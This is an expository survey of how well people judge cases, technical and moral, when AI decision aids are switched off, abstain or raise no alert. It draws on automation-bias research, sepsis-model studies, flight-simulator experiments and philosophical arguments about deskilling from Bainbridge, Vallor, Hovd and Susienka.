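# Human judgment when AI decision aids are switched off or give no recommendation

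## The question and the situations it covers

Organisations that use AI to advise on decisions usually let a person make the final decision. A doctor may reject a suggested diagnosis, for example, and a caseworker may set aside a risk score. This assumes that the person has independent judgment, meaning that they can reach a decision from the facts of the case, and defend it, without a machine's recommendation. That ability matters most when the system gives no recommendation because it is off, has handed the case back, or has flagged nothing. Researchers who study how people work with automation have examined such situations for decades, notably in aviation. Philosophers have asked whether concerns about technical skill also apply to moral judgment, for which there is much less evidence.

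A hospital doctor might have a patient with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Three causes are common: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each needs a different drug. An AI system uses the chest X-ray, laboratory results and vital signs to score each cause from 0 to 100. For this patient, the screen shows two scores and, in place of the third, the message "the model defers to you". Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, showed that message to clinicians, who first had to tick a box accepting that the AI might or might not suspect the disease and that they had to make the assessment themselves.

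At that moment the hospital is relying on a doctor to notice that the question about the third disease is still open, answer it from the X-ray and the blood results, and decide independently whether to prescribe. Some hospital managers doubt that they can count on this. At an industry meeting in April 2026, Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, called the human in the loop "sort of a bulwark for safety" but said that relying on it was not sustainable, because people are bad at monitoring algorithms and there are too few of them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care told the same panel that doctors increasingly trust AI and will not check every summary it produces.

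### Withdrawal, abstention and the missing alert

A person can be without a recommendation in three quite different situations.

In a withdrawal, the person knows that the system is off or unreachable because of an outage, a suspension or a decision to stop using it. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses reported getting too many. The model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Staff who know that the alerts are off also know that they have to spot sepsis themselves. The question is whether they still can, and doing so is harder after an outage in the middle of a night shift than after a suspension with a week's notice.

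In an abstention, the system is running but displays a notice that it gives no recommendation on this case, as happened with the respiratory patient. Engineers call this design selective prediction, in which the model's output appears on some cases and the rest go to a person. The person again knows that a decision is due, but also knows that a machine has processed the case and that its output was withheld, and may read a meaning into that. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians left more patients undertreated after the message than they did with no AI at all, although designers have mostly assumed that people will decide as though no AI existed.

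A missing alert is harder on the person than either of these situations. The system is running and flags nothing, which the person may take as a sign that nothing is wrong. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that researchers checked the sepsis model's scores against adult admissions at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. At an alert threshold within the vendor's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

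It is worth working out what the absence of an alert is worth on those figures. Patients with sepsis and no alert make up about 4.7% of everyone admitted. Spread over the 82% who trigger no alert, that is roughly one patient in eighteen, against one in fourteen among all patients. A nurse who treats the blank screen as an all-clear is leaning on very little. (The researchers left out admissions to the wards where alerts were live, so the figures describe the model and not how nurses respond to it.)

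More ordinary cases are similar. For example, a doctor using a prescribing program that warns of drug interactions may enter two drugs that should not go together, see no warning, and sign the prescription. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of such programs, notes that clinicians may miss a mistake simply because nothing alerted them to it. People may be most inclined to rely on the program when it gives no warning. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that people hand responsibility to the machine most readily when its advice is that a case is normal.

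The situations differ more in what the person knows than in the state of the machine. If the alert feed breaks down and nobody tells the ward, the engineers know there is an outage, but the nurses see only that no alert has appeared. A hospital that rehearses announced shutdowns therefore learns how its staff cope when they know the system is off, but little about whether they would catch a septic patient when it seems to be working.

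### How the safeguard can fail

Without a recommendation, a person may not notice that there is a decision to make. They may notice but be unable to decide well because they lack knowledge or practice. Or they may be able to decide well but hold back, whether by waiting for the system to return, by passing the case along, or because they do not feel responsible for the outcome.

These failures fit a more general account of when a person supervising an AI system reduces risk, given in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper names four conditions. The person needs causal power (some action open to them would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know that the risk is imminent and which action would help), self-control (they can keep their attention on the job and carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to avert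 the harm). Epistemic access covers both noticing a problem and knowing what to do about it. It is useful to separate the two because a missing alert makes problems harder to notice, while a long spell without practice makes it harder to know what to do. Even an alert, skilled and willing person can't avert the harm without causal power, for example if the stop button is broken.

In *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019), John McDermid writes that people can intervene only if they have the time, knowledge and skills, and that the knowledge must come from somewhere other than the system. A judge using a sentencing program can still consult the case law, but someone whose only source is the program will end up clicking "OK" on whatever it recommends. McDermid expects skills to fade when people rarely use them, as may happen to drivers of highly automated cars. He also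 points to evidence that people may be unwilling to override technology they have learnt to trust. Training in the task itself would not fix that unwillingness.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied felt responsibility in *Don't blame me*, an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight something went wrong, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. The last flight ended in a crash whatever the participant chose. Afterwards, people with only one available action felt less morally responsible than everyone else, and thought they had known less and had less causal influence on the crash. The researchers found no difference in felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and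 six actions. The single-action group also made the most accurate decisions, because the AI had left them only the right action.

A person with only one button to press arguably is less responsible, and Sterz and colleagues would agree, because they treat causal power, knowledge and self-control as together sufficient for moral responsibility. But someone who has pressed the only available button for a year may still feel less responsible when the system is gone and all six actions are open. Faas and colleagues did not test this. The AI was present throughout their study, the participants were not experts, and nobody was at risk.

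People may fail to notice that a decision is needed, be unable to make it, or be unwilling to make it, and few studies bear on all three failures at once. When participants are told to work without the system, they don't have to notice that a decision is needed, so the experiment measures their ability. A slow reaction to an unannounced fault may come from inattention or from rusty skills, and reaction time alone cannot distinguish the two. The studies that follow therefore need to be read with all three failures in mind.

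### Terms from the study of automation

Automation complacency means checking an automated system, or whatever it monitors, less than the task requires because the system usually works. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions differ but generally agree that a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traces complacency to competition for attention. It appears when people have other tasks to do by hand at the same time, so laziness is a poor explanation. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

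Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as trusting AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny and lists it among the risks to human autonomy. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes an older definition in which people use the machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the cue instead of investigating for themselves.

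People who rely too heavily on an automated system can make omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them, and commission errors, in which they take a wrong action because the system recommended it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates omission with the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film and had ignored alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not step in. The paper's account of the British Post Office case fits commission, although no AI was involved. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people believed its figures over substantial evidence to the contrary.

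Commission errors come from following a recommendation, so they matter less when there is none. Omission errors are the typical mistake after a missing alert. An abstention can cause a similar error if the doctor takes "the model defers to you" to mean that the disease is probably absent. When the aid is withdrawn, neither label fits well, and the main suspected cause of errors is deskilling.

Deskilling is a lasting fall in unaided performance caused by lack of practice while a machine does the work. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without machine help, and researchers can measure it before, between or after periods of help. A doctor who follows bad advice shows automation bias. To show that deskilling has occurred, researchers must take the advice away and find that the doctor performs worse than before and that the loss lasts. Automation bias and deskilling may be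 connected. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation, particularly one from a large language model, reduces the effort people put into their own interpretation, and that this effort is the practice that maintains the skill. In late October 2026, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

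Moral deskilling is the supposed loss of skill at noticing, weighing and deciding moral questions from lack of practice. This loss has not yet been established. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on it consists mostly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews.

Human oversight is a person's legal or organisational duty to watch an automated system and to disregard, override or stop it when needed. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. This duty is separate from the capacity for independent judgment, so an organisation can assign oversight to someone who has lost that capacity. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point, that an operator's judgment can diminish while their formal authority stays the same.

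### Moral judgment and the missing answer key

Suppose the respiratory patient told a nurse last week that she never wanted to be on a ventilator again. She is now too breathless to confirm it, and her son demands one. Even if all three disease scores were available and correct, the doctor would still not know what to do. A judgment is moral when it depends on what people are owed, not only on the facts. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes the factual question "Is this tumor cancerous?" from "What's the right thing to do here?", which he says is for humans.

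In practice, most decisions involve both factual and moral judgment. Whether to give antibiotics on weak evidence depends on the odds of pneumonia and on how much worse it is to leave a sick patient untreated than to treat a healthy one unnecessarily. The second part is a judgment about harm to people, even if nobody involved would call it moral.

This difference affects how researchers can score judgments. Jabbour and colleagues graded their clinicians against diagnoses that several physicians had later established from the patients' charts, so a missed pneumonia could count as an error, as a missed tumour can. Reviewing the chart later would not settle the ventilator case, and experienced doctors might disagree about it without any of them having misread a fact. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether moral judgment has declined just by comparing error rates before and after.

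Psychologists have worked around this by splitting moral behaviour into parts, usually with James Rest's four-component model. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* describes the model as a sequence in which a person recognises that a situation has morally relevant features (sensitivity), judges what would be right, intends to do it, and acts. These parts correspond closely to the three failures. Sensitivity is noticing, judgment is ability, and intention and action belong to willingness. The later parts get less attention. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a review about therapists who treat swallowing disorders, found plenty on recognising and reasoning about dilemmas but comparatively little on what it takes to act under time pressure, hierarchy or fear of a lawsuit.

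Several things remain measurable without an answer key:

- Noticing a moral issue. A researcher can present a case with an unannounced moral problem in it and record who raises it. Questionnaires are cheaper. The one in *Physical Therapists’ Ethical and Moral Sensitivity* has nine statements, each rated from 1 to 6, for a total between 9 and 54. But it records what people say about themselves, and someone who overlooks moral problems is badly placed to report it.
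- Giving reasons. The Defining Issues Test, which Rest built and researchers have used in more than 40 countries, measures moral reasoning. The approach behind it, as *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* explains, sorts reasons by type: self-interest, the upkeep of rules and social order, or principles that go beyond existing rules. Ranking those types is itself a moral position. Nor is it clear that better reasons mean better conduct; *Psychometric evaluation of the Ethical Caring Competency Scale in nursing* calls the relation between moral judgment and ethical behaviour among nurses unclear.
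- Consistency. Does the person decide the same case the same way a month later, or when only the patient's name has changed? A consistent person can of course be consistently wrong.
- Resistance to bad advice. Researchers can give two groups opposite advice on the same dilemma. If both groups move towards whatever they were told, the advice is moving people regardless of its merits, and nobody has to settle which side was right.
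- Willingness to decide. This covers how often people decline, delay or hand the case on, and whether they feel responsible afterwards. Handing on is not always a failure, since a doctor who takes the ventilator case to an ethics committee may be doing exactly what the patient is owed.

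## Arguments that judgment withers without practice, and the replies

The worry that people lose judgment they do not use predates AI decision aids. Bainbridge (1983) set it out for industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation*, and philosophers later extended it to moral judgment. The moral version is harder to test and faces objections that the industrial one does not.

### Bainbridge's argument

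Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that an engineer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. After a long time watching a screen, experienced operators may perform like beginners. If the output starts to swing after they take over, they will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. They also take over only when something unusual has happened, so they need to be better than average.

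Bainbridge argues that the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also depends on practice. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. She compares unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Classroom teaching is not enough without practical exercises, because trainees understand and remember little of it.

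Even an operator who has kept every skill lacks a current picture of the process when taking over suddenly. Someone already running it by hand knows its state and what it will do next, but that knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it. A nurse whose sepsis alerts go down at three in the morning is in much the same position as the operator who takes over suddenly, however good that nurse is at recognising sepsis.

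Operators step in less often as a system becomes more reliable, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Operators who deal with alarms all day stay in practice.

Unlike the operator of a plant that runs itself, a doctor with an AI diagnostic score on the screen still examines the patient and signs the prescription, so some practice remains. But Bainbridge also considered computers that only advise, and wrote that an operator who follows advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also wondered whether operators would learn much about a plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. How much practice a doctor gets while using a decision aid therefore depends a lot on whether the doctor forms a view before looking at the score.

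She bases her argument on other people's studies and presents some of it as speculation. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to her paper in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three areas that depend on complex technology to find out where the ironies persisted.

### Vallor's argument about moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the same reasoning to soldiers. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues roughly as follows:

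1. People build moral skill by repetition, much as they learn a craft. Someone becomes good at honesty by practising it, and learns along the way whom to tell the truth, when and how.
2. The practice has to take place in real situations, with the chance to learn from mistakes and from people who already have the skill. Textbooks are not enough, and Vallor doubts that war games or virtual-reality simulators carry enough moral weight.
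3. Automated weapons and targeting software take over the situations in which soldiers get this practice, such as deciding whom to attack and with how much force.
4. Soldiers therefore fail to develop the skill, or fail to keep it.

Vallor doubts it would help if armed forces kept a person in charge to approve or veto the machine's proposals, because approving a decision exercises fewer skills than making one. The supervisor may have to watch dozens or hundreds of drones and decide in a fraction of a second. Vallor also imagines a program that defends a government network and needs a supervisor's permission to strike back at an intruder. The supervisor would need experience of making such decisions to judge whether the counterattack is proportionate, but nobody gets that experience once the program makes the decisions.

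None of this assumes that the machine decides badly. Vallor grants for the sake of argument that robots might one day use force with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She would still regret the loss of human skill, as people regret the loss of handicrafts even when factories make good products. She also has a practical reason for wanting people to keep this kind of moral skill. Many officers already lack it, but if nobody in the chain of command has it, nobody can apply the rules of engagement well when a situation gets out of control.

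In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Vallor extends the claim to new media and social robots, and adds that the same technologies could also rebuild or improve moral skills. She thinks market and cultural forces do not currently favour that outcome. As examples, her paper on the military describes software that would leave decisions to soldiers but could point out morally relevant features of a battlefield, or show them how their pattern of decisions compares with norms of courage and restraint.

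Vallor writes that whether a technology deskills anyone is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on the setting. She notes that computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She offers no measurements of soldiers' moral skill before and after automation.

The comparison with industrial plants is weakest on the second premise. An operator who misjudges an adjustment sees the output swing, but a doctor who puts the breathless patient on a ventilator against her earlier wishes gets no such signal. Bainbridge thought that operators' knowledge develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked. Vallor also thinks learners need corrective feedback, from people who already have the skill. On her account, doctors on a ward without such people would make many decisions but learn little from them, whether or not the ward used AI.

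### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The claim that experienced people lose a skill they had is different from the claim that newcomers never acquire it. Bainbridge mentions both. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Vallor's network supervisor counts as a newcomer because they have never made the decisions they are supposed to check.

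Claims about experienced doctors and claims about trainees need different evidence. A study can measure an experienced doctor's performance before and after a period of AI help. A trainee who has used AI since the first day has no such baseline, so researchers have to compare that trainee with people who learned without AI. Those people probably trained in other years or at other hospitals and differ in other ways too. The colonoscopy findings discussed in a later section concern experienced doctors and leave the question about trainees open.

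The remedies also differ, since a lapsed skill may come back after a refresher, but a skill that someone never formed has to be taught from the start by a person who has it. A hospital could take years to notice that newer staff never learned to work without the system, because outages go smoothly as long as senior staff remember how. Once they retire, the same outage may go badly. Strictly speaking, this would not be deskilling, because nobody's unaided performance fell, although Vallor uses the word both for losing a skill and for never forming one.

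### Practice outside the assisted task

Moral judgment, unlike reading chest X-rays, is part of everyone's life outside work. People keep promises, share things out, and decide whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. If moral skill depends on this kind of practice, an AI system that takes over a few decisions at work removes only a little of it.

In *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Sigurd Hovd, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, replies that Vallor's conclusion follows only if military virtue is a distinct kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If courage in battle is a form of ordinary courage, a reasonably decent person already has most of what is needed and has to learn how to apply it. He adds that most soldiers see too little combat to form moral habits from it alone, so their training must build on something they already have. And if only war could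 teach people to judge the conduct of war, civilians would have no basis for overseeing an army.

Hovd's main example, which Vallor also uses, is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who supported the American operation at My Lai in Vietnam on 16 March 1968. American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers there. When Thompson realised what was happening, he landed between the advancing troops and fleeing civilians. Hovd points out that before Thompson joined the army, he had been a boy scout and active in his church, and that his family valued discipline and integrity and spoke out against racism in Georgia. Hovd thinks such a person could have the moral character to supervise autonomous weapons without having learned it in battle.

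One admirable man is weak evidence, though, and the soldiers who did the killing presumably had families and churches too. Thompson also saw the massacre himself. Hovd accepts that a person in a new setting must still work out what is going on and may need new practical skills. That is a large part of the difficulty in a hospital. A doctor may be thoughtful and fair in private life and still not know how much weight to give a patient's remark last week about ventilators, or may not realise that it matters. Everyday life probably maintains people's concern for others and their ability to give reasons, but it is less clear that it maintains their ability to notice a moral problem inside a technical task.

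People could also get less everyday practice at judgment. Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, thinks most of moral life happens in ordinary dealings with other people, and he worries that screens and apps are replacing some of them. If he is right, the reply holds only for people who use AI in a limited part of their lives.

### Institutions as the cause

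Hovd's second argument is about the organisation rather than the individual. What counts as skill depends on the setting in which a person uses it. For example, American college basketball banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, allegedly because Lew Alcindor was so strong. A player who relied on dunking would have been less effective after the ban, though just as fit. Hovd thinks something similar happens to soldiers and commanders when new technology changes what their institution can do.

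Hovd illustrates this with American drone strikes. Drones reduced the money, staff and political risk involved in each strike, which allowed the United States to carry out many more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes by arguing that nothing about the technology itself broke the laws of war and that the country had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this defense considers the technology in the abstract and ignores the scale of its use, including the effect on civilians of living under armed drones. A drone operator with good moral judgment may not see the combined effect of all the strikes, so Hovd expects the problem to appear more among military leaders than among operators.

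Vallor partly agrees. She accepts that an army can cause the same loss without machines by teaching officers to use decision trees and legalistic templates instead of moral reasoning. So if the staff of an AI-assisted benefits office stop thinking about fairness, the cause may be strict targets rather than the software, and switching off the software would leave the targets in place.

Hovd goes further and says that it is mostly not a problem for the institution if ethical knowledge moves from professionals' intuitions into the design of technology and procedures. That may be true while everything is working, but when the system is off, the people on duty can't use knowledge that existed only in its design and have to rely on their own.

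### Freed attention and fallible judges

Another reply is that when a machine takes over some work, people can use the time for something else. A doctor who no longer has to puzzle over an X-ray could spend those minutes finding out what the patient wants. Some old evidence from aviation supports this. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported that on autopilot they planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, but more deeply in an aircraft emergency, when the autopilot freed them to think about other things. In another study she cites, manual control worked better for a single simple task, but the autopilot helped in a busy cockpit simulator.

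Green suggests a similar division for moral problems, in which AI would handle the easier ones and people would concentrate on the hardest. He compares it to flying, where he says airlines leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot and pilots keep take-off and landing because those take the most skill. But pilots take off and land on every flight, while hard moral cases on a ward come up irregularly, and a doctor who sees only those might get too few to stay in practice. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

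The reply that AI gives doctors more time for moral questions probably depends on how hospitals use that time, since they may have doctors see more patients instead. If doctors do spend it on moral questions, they could become worse at reading X-rays but better at talking to patients about what should happen to them.

What people would lose can also be overrated. People are sometimes tired, frightened or prejudiced, and practice can strengthen bad habits as well as good ones. Vallor concedes that a reduction in civilian casualties would have to count in favour of autonomous weapons. These are serious reasons to use a machine that performs better, but they matter less when the machine is off, because a person then has to decide. A patient treated during an outage needs a doctor whose judgment is as good as it would have been without years of AI help.

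### The argument from dignity and agency

Some philosophers object to handing over moral decisions even if nobody loses any skill. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka considers life-changing decisions made by someone with a duty towards the person affected, such as a judge's sentence or a doctor's choice of treatment. She holds that the person affected is owed "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply because they are moral agents. To show it, somebody must endorse the decision for this particular person, understanding what it will mean for their life. An AI system can supply a prediction, but on her view it cannot take on that responsibility. A patient would therefore be wronged if a doctor merely passed on the system's conclusion, even if human experts would have reached the same one.

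She considers the objection that an unbiased AI judge would treat everyone alike and so treat them as equals. She replies that equal treatment by a machine would still leave each defendant without recognition from another human.

The second half of her argument is about the person who hands over the decision. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, she argues that people who stop making such decisions lose their sense of responsibility for their society and let the capacities behind it weaken. This half relies on predictions about what happens to people, so evidence could count against it. The first half depends on what the patient or defendant is owed, whatever the evidence about skill shows.

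How far Susienka's argument applies to decision aids depends on how people use them. A doctor who reads a score, thinks about it and decides has borne the weight of the decision in Susienka's sense, unlike one who just clicks "accept". Susienka does not think a power to override the system would be enough, because she expects psychological and institutional pressure to stop people using it. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues fits her concern to some degree, since people who could take only the action the AI had left them felt less responsible for the crash.

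Susienka allows exceptions, such as letting people who have suffered biased treatment have an AI judge if they prefer one. Her argument leaves open the hard case where the system is down and the only doctor available has never decided without it. The patient will get a human decision from someone who takes the responsibility seriously, but it may be a poor one. The patient is owed both dignity and competence, and a hospital that wants to provide both has to keep its doctors able to decide without the system.

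### What the arguments predict

These arguments still have little direct evidence about AI to support them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* gathered 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers dealt with AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The reviewers describe the idea that AI erodes higher-order thinking as a hypothesis. They searched only for harms and did not grade the quality of the studies.

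The review also cites an earlier scare as a reason for caution. Some writers had predicted that heavy use of digital devices would cause "digital dementia", but broad reviews of the evidence found that the average effect of digital media on cognitive performance was often trivial.

The arguments do at least lead to different expectations, which the evidence in later sections can support or undermine.

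| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced people lose a skill | Unaided performance falls after months of AI help, most of all among those who do least by hand, and stays down | Performance holds steady, or recovers within a shift |
| Newcomers never acquire it | People who trained with AI do worse without it than equally experienced people who trained without it, even after a refresher | The two groups do equally well, or a refresher closes the gap |
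| Moral skill fades as technical skill does | People miss more unannounced moral problems, or give weaker reasons, in the kind of case the AI used to decide | They do as well as colleagues who always decided for themselves |
| Institutions cause the loss | The same AI has different effects under different working rules, and similar losses occur where staff follow rigid procedures without AI | The loss follows the AI wherever an organisation introduces it |
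| Help frees attention for moral questions | People with technical help raise and discuss more moral questions | They handle more cases and raise no more questions than before |

People who do badly in the first minutes after a system stops may have lost skill, or they may lack the current picture of the situation that Bainbridge described. Testing them again once they have had time to catch up should show which. An hour-long experiment can show whether people stop paying attention or follow bad advice, including bad moral advice, but it cannot show how ten years of assisted work affects a doctor's judgment.

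## Simulator experiments on automation that fails or stops

In a simulator, researchers can make an aid fail whenever they choose, which they could rarely do while treating real patients. They can also give the same task to people without an aid. Most of these experiments concern cockpits and control rooms. They mainly show how people notice and cope with a failure, and are only indirectly relevant to moral judgment.

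### Why people miss the first failure

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes complacency to competition between tasks for attention. While the system works, checking it turns up nothing, so people shift their attention to tasks that need it and are looking elsewhere when the system first fails.

A simple model makes this more exact. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, described four influences on whether a person looks at a particular display:

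P(look) = S − Ef + Ex + V

S is salience, or how much the display stands out. Ef is the effort of shifting attention to it. Ex is expectancy, or how likely the person thinks something is to happen there. V is the value of the task that the display serves. Researchers have to assign a number to each term for a given workplace.

Suppose a nurse relies on sepsis alerts while looking after six patients. The bedside monitor at the far end of the ward doesn't stand out and takes effort to check. If the alerts have caught every case so far, the nurse also hardly expects to find anything there. The value of the task is then the only reason left to check the monitor, and even a nurse who cares a great deal about sepsis may not go over.

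People least expect automation to fail just before its first failure, so they handle that failure worst. Wickens lists three things that can go wrong then: people may not notice the problem, they may notice it but lack the current picture of the process that Bainbridge described, or they may have lost the manual skill.

Seeing a failure seems to change people's behaviour more than being warned about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic alarm and fault-diagnosis system. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen the misses checked the alarms more afterwards and made fewer omission errors. However, they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses, and followed wrong ones as often as the others did. A nurse who has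 once found a septic patient without an alert may therefore watch more closely for missing alerts, but be no more sceptical of a wrong score.

Alberdi (2009) argues that such errors may often come from how people make decisions under uncertainty rather than from complacency, and that how people use a computer's help varies with the case, their skill and the program's design. This seems right about the nurse, who may be using limited time sensibly by checking a dependable alert feed less often, but will still sometimes miss a patient.

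### The same events with and without an aid

People miss things even without automation, so a count of what they miss while using it is weak evidence that the automation is to blame. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with a comparison group that worked without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published the experiment in a journal in 1999.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. Throughout, they used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. The flights included 100 of these events in all. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the monitor could miss an event or give a wrong instruction,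 and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

The monitor gave no message for six of the events, so both groups of students had to spot these for themselves. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it.

For another six events, the monitor gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, and almost a quarter of them followed it every time. Yet they still did better overall than the students who had no monitor:

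| Average number of events handled correctly | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the monitor was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events where it gave no message | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The last two figures for the wrong instructions follow from the totals and the other rows.)

The monitor led to about eleven more correct responses when it was right, about two fewer when it gave no message, and about four fewer when it was wrong, for a net gain of five. An organisation should keep the monitor if every event matters equally. But events on a ward do not matter equally, and each missing message reduced correct responses by roughly three times as much as each correct message increased them. An AI system may well miss the unusual cases, where a doctor's attention matters most.

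The scoring makes the students without a monitor look slightly better than they were. On the six unannounced events, pressing any button counted as noticing, even the wrong one, while on the ordinary events only the right response counted. This may partly explain why these students caught 97% of the six but handled only 82% of the ordinary events correctly. The comparison between the groups is still fair because both were scored the same way.

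Students with the monitor kept the symbol on target no better than the others and found the work just as difficult. This fits the attentional account less well, because if they were spending less attention on the gauges, they should have had more for the joystick. Perhaps they did not put the attention they saved to good use. The result is also weak evidence against the hope that a doctor who spends less time on X-rays will think harder about what the patient wants.

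The students underestimated the monitor, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they missed events. Students who agreed more strongly that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). They answered these questions after the flights, though, so some may have been making excuses for a poor performance.

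In a follow-up experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot did multiplication problems as well as helping to watch the instruments. Students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and Skitka found no significant difference between individuals and pairs. Training students about these errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of events they missed. A hospital that has two people watch the same alerts cannot assume that one will catch what the other misses.

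### Wrong advice and missing advice

Skitka's monitor kept working before and after each failure, so students could easily overlook a missing message. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when an aid that people have come to depend on for diagnosing problems suddenly gives no advice.

Participants worked on a simulation of environmental process control, some with a decision aid and a control group without one. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, so that people would come to rely on it, and then failed unexpectedly. One group then got wrong advice, a condition the researchers called "automation wrong", and another got no advice, which they called "automation gone".

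Earlier research on decision aids had not separated the type of failure from how much people expected it. Here, both groups had the same kind of experience with a perfect aid before their first failure, so a difference between them was more likely to come from the type of failure.

When the aid was correct, people made faster and more accurate diagnoses with less workload. When it failed, all three got worse. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Missing advice also slowed people down, and Wickens and colleagues attribute both the delay and the loss of accuracy to complacency.

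A likely reason is that wrong advice gives people an answer, and they won't look for another unless they have some reason to doubt it. Without advice, they still have to find the answer, but nothing steers them towards a wrong one. Skitka's results are consistent with this, as her students followed 65% of the wrong instructions but missed only 41% of the unannounced events.

For a hospital, this suggests that when a system has low confidence about a patient, withholding the score does less harm than showing a wrong score with high confidence. Wickens and colleagues recommend that decision aids show when their confidence is lower. A doctor who sees this can go back to the X-ray and blood results.

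The advantage depends on the doctor knowing there is something to decide, so it does not carry over to missing alerts, which Skitka's students often overlooked. The deferral experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that even an explicit message is not always enough.

People may have taken longer because they weren't paying attention or because they found the task difficult. A hospital would address inattention by making outages obvious, and difficulty by keeping doctors in practice. A few extra minutes may not matter for a routine prescription, but they could matter a great deal for someone who is struggling to breathe.

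### Aids that do more of the work

People may cope worse with a failure if the aid had taken over more of their thinking. Wickens compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. A collision-avoidance aid, for example, could take over progressively more of a pilot's work by showing all the nearby aircraft, picking out the most dangerous one, suggesting that the pilot climb or turn left, or ordering a climb.

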